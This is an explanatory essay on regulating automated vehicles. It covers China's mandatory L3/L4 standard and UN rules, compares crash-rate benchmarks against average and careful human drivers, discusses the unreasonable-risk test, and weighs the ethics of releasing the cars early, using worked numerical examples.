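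China's new standard combines a review of the company's safety capability, an audit of its safety dossier and third-party tests in simulation, on a track and on the road, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The standard also covers remote assistance and will apply to all vehicle types from July 2028. The third-party tests give the regulator evidence that doesn't come from the manufacturer, but they can cover only a small number of situations. The public will learn little from the standard unless the authorities also start publishing crash data.

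The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules but said they should not count as "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). The same caution applies to all these systems, since each is designed on the expectation that some dangers will be discovered only after release.

### Which driver the car has to beat

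Crash statistics usually compare automated cars with the average human driver. The UN, British and Chinese rules refer instead to a stricter standard, a driver who is competent and either careful or attentive.

Suppose human drivers average four injury crashes per million miles, and impaired or distracted drivers do 10% of the driving but have half of the crashes. Sober, attentive drivers then have about 2.2 injury crashes per million miles. An automated fleet with three per million miles would have 25% fewer than the average human driver but about 35% more than sober, attentive drivers.

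The stricter standard is fairer to people who drive carefully. There are no mileage figures for careful drivers, but a developer can simulate one with a set reaction time and braking force and see which crashes that driver would avoid. The developer could also define how a careful driver behaves and check whether the car does the same. Guidance on the UN regulation, proposed by the UK in May 2026, would allow either approach and ask manufacturers to explain their choice (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement using quite different models of a careful driver.

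ISO's standards and Waymo's safety case use another test, the absence of unreasonable risk. This test can catch problems that don't show up in an average. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over some distance, two of them road workers, and an automated fleet would kill 50, four of them road workers. Koopman and Widen object to treating a lower total as sufficient when the cars shift risk onto vulnerable people. If engineers could reasonably fix whatever causes the extra road-worker deaths, a regulator would have good grounds to call the risk unreasonable even though the fleet saves lives overall. But "unreasonable" has no numerical threshold, and a company that judges its own product may judge it too generously.

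These tests work better together because a crash rate shows whether the cars do less harm overall, while a review of particular hazards shows whether anyone is exposed to a risk that the company could remove.

### Releasing cars early to save lives

People continue to die in crashes while developers try to meet a strict standard. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Kalra and Groves compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, and in some the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

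A simpler example shows where the benefit of early release comes from. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year, and automated cars could immediately take over a tenth of the driving, which accounts for 4,000 of those deaths. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, or 2,000 over five years that would otherwise be spent waiting for better cars. Cars that are 75% safer would save 3,000 a year. If early release made those better cars available one year sooner, it would save another 2,600 lives. The case for early release therefore depends heavily on whether driving among the public improves the software faster than further testing would.

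It also assumes that someone can tell when the cars are 10% safer. Under the method Kalra and Paddock used for their 11-billion-mile figure, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would need more than 240 years to drive that far. A fleet that did a tenth of all American driving would need about two months, but regulators would have to approve it before they knew whether the cars were safer. If that fleet were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, it would add about 400 deaths a year instead of preventing 400.

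The main ethical objection is that early release puts people using the roads now at risk so that others can benefit later. Pedestrians, unlike robotaxi passengers, cannot opt out of that risk. Supporters can reply that delay also puts people at risk today, because human drivers will kill some people whom automated cars would have spared.

The argument for releasing the cars is convincing if they are safer than human drivers on the day of release, since total deaths would then fall immediately. Some people would still die who would have been safe among human drivers, which is a reason to repair known faults quickly and compensate victims. The objection to release is much stronger if a developer releases cars that may be worse than human drivers and expects them to improve with experience. The people hit in the meantime would be harmed by an experiment they had not agreed to. If the fleet grows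 in steps, a regulator can limit the harm by deciding in advance which results would mean halting its growth.
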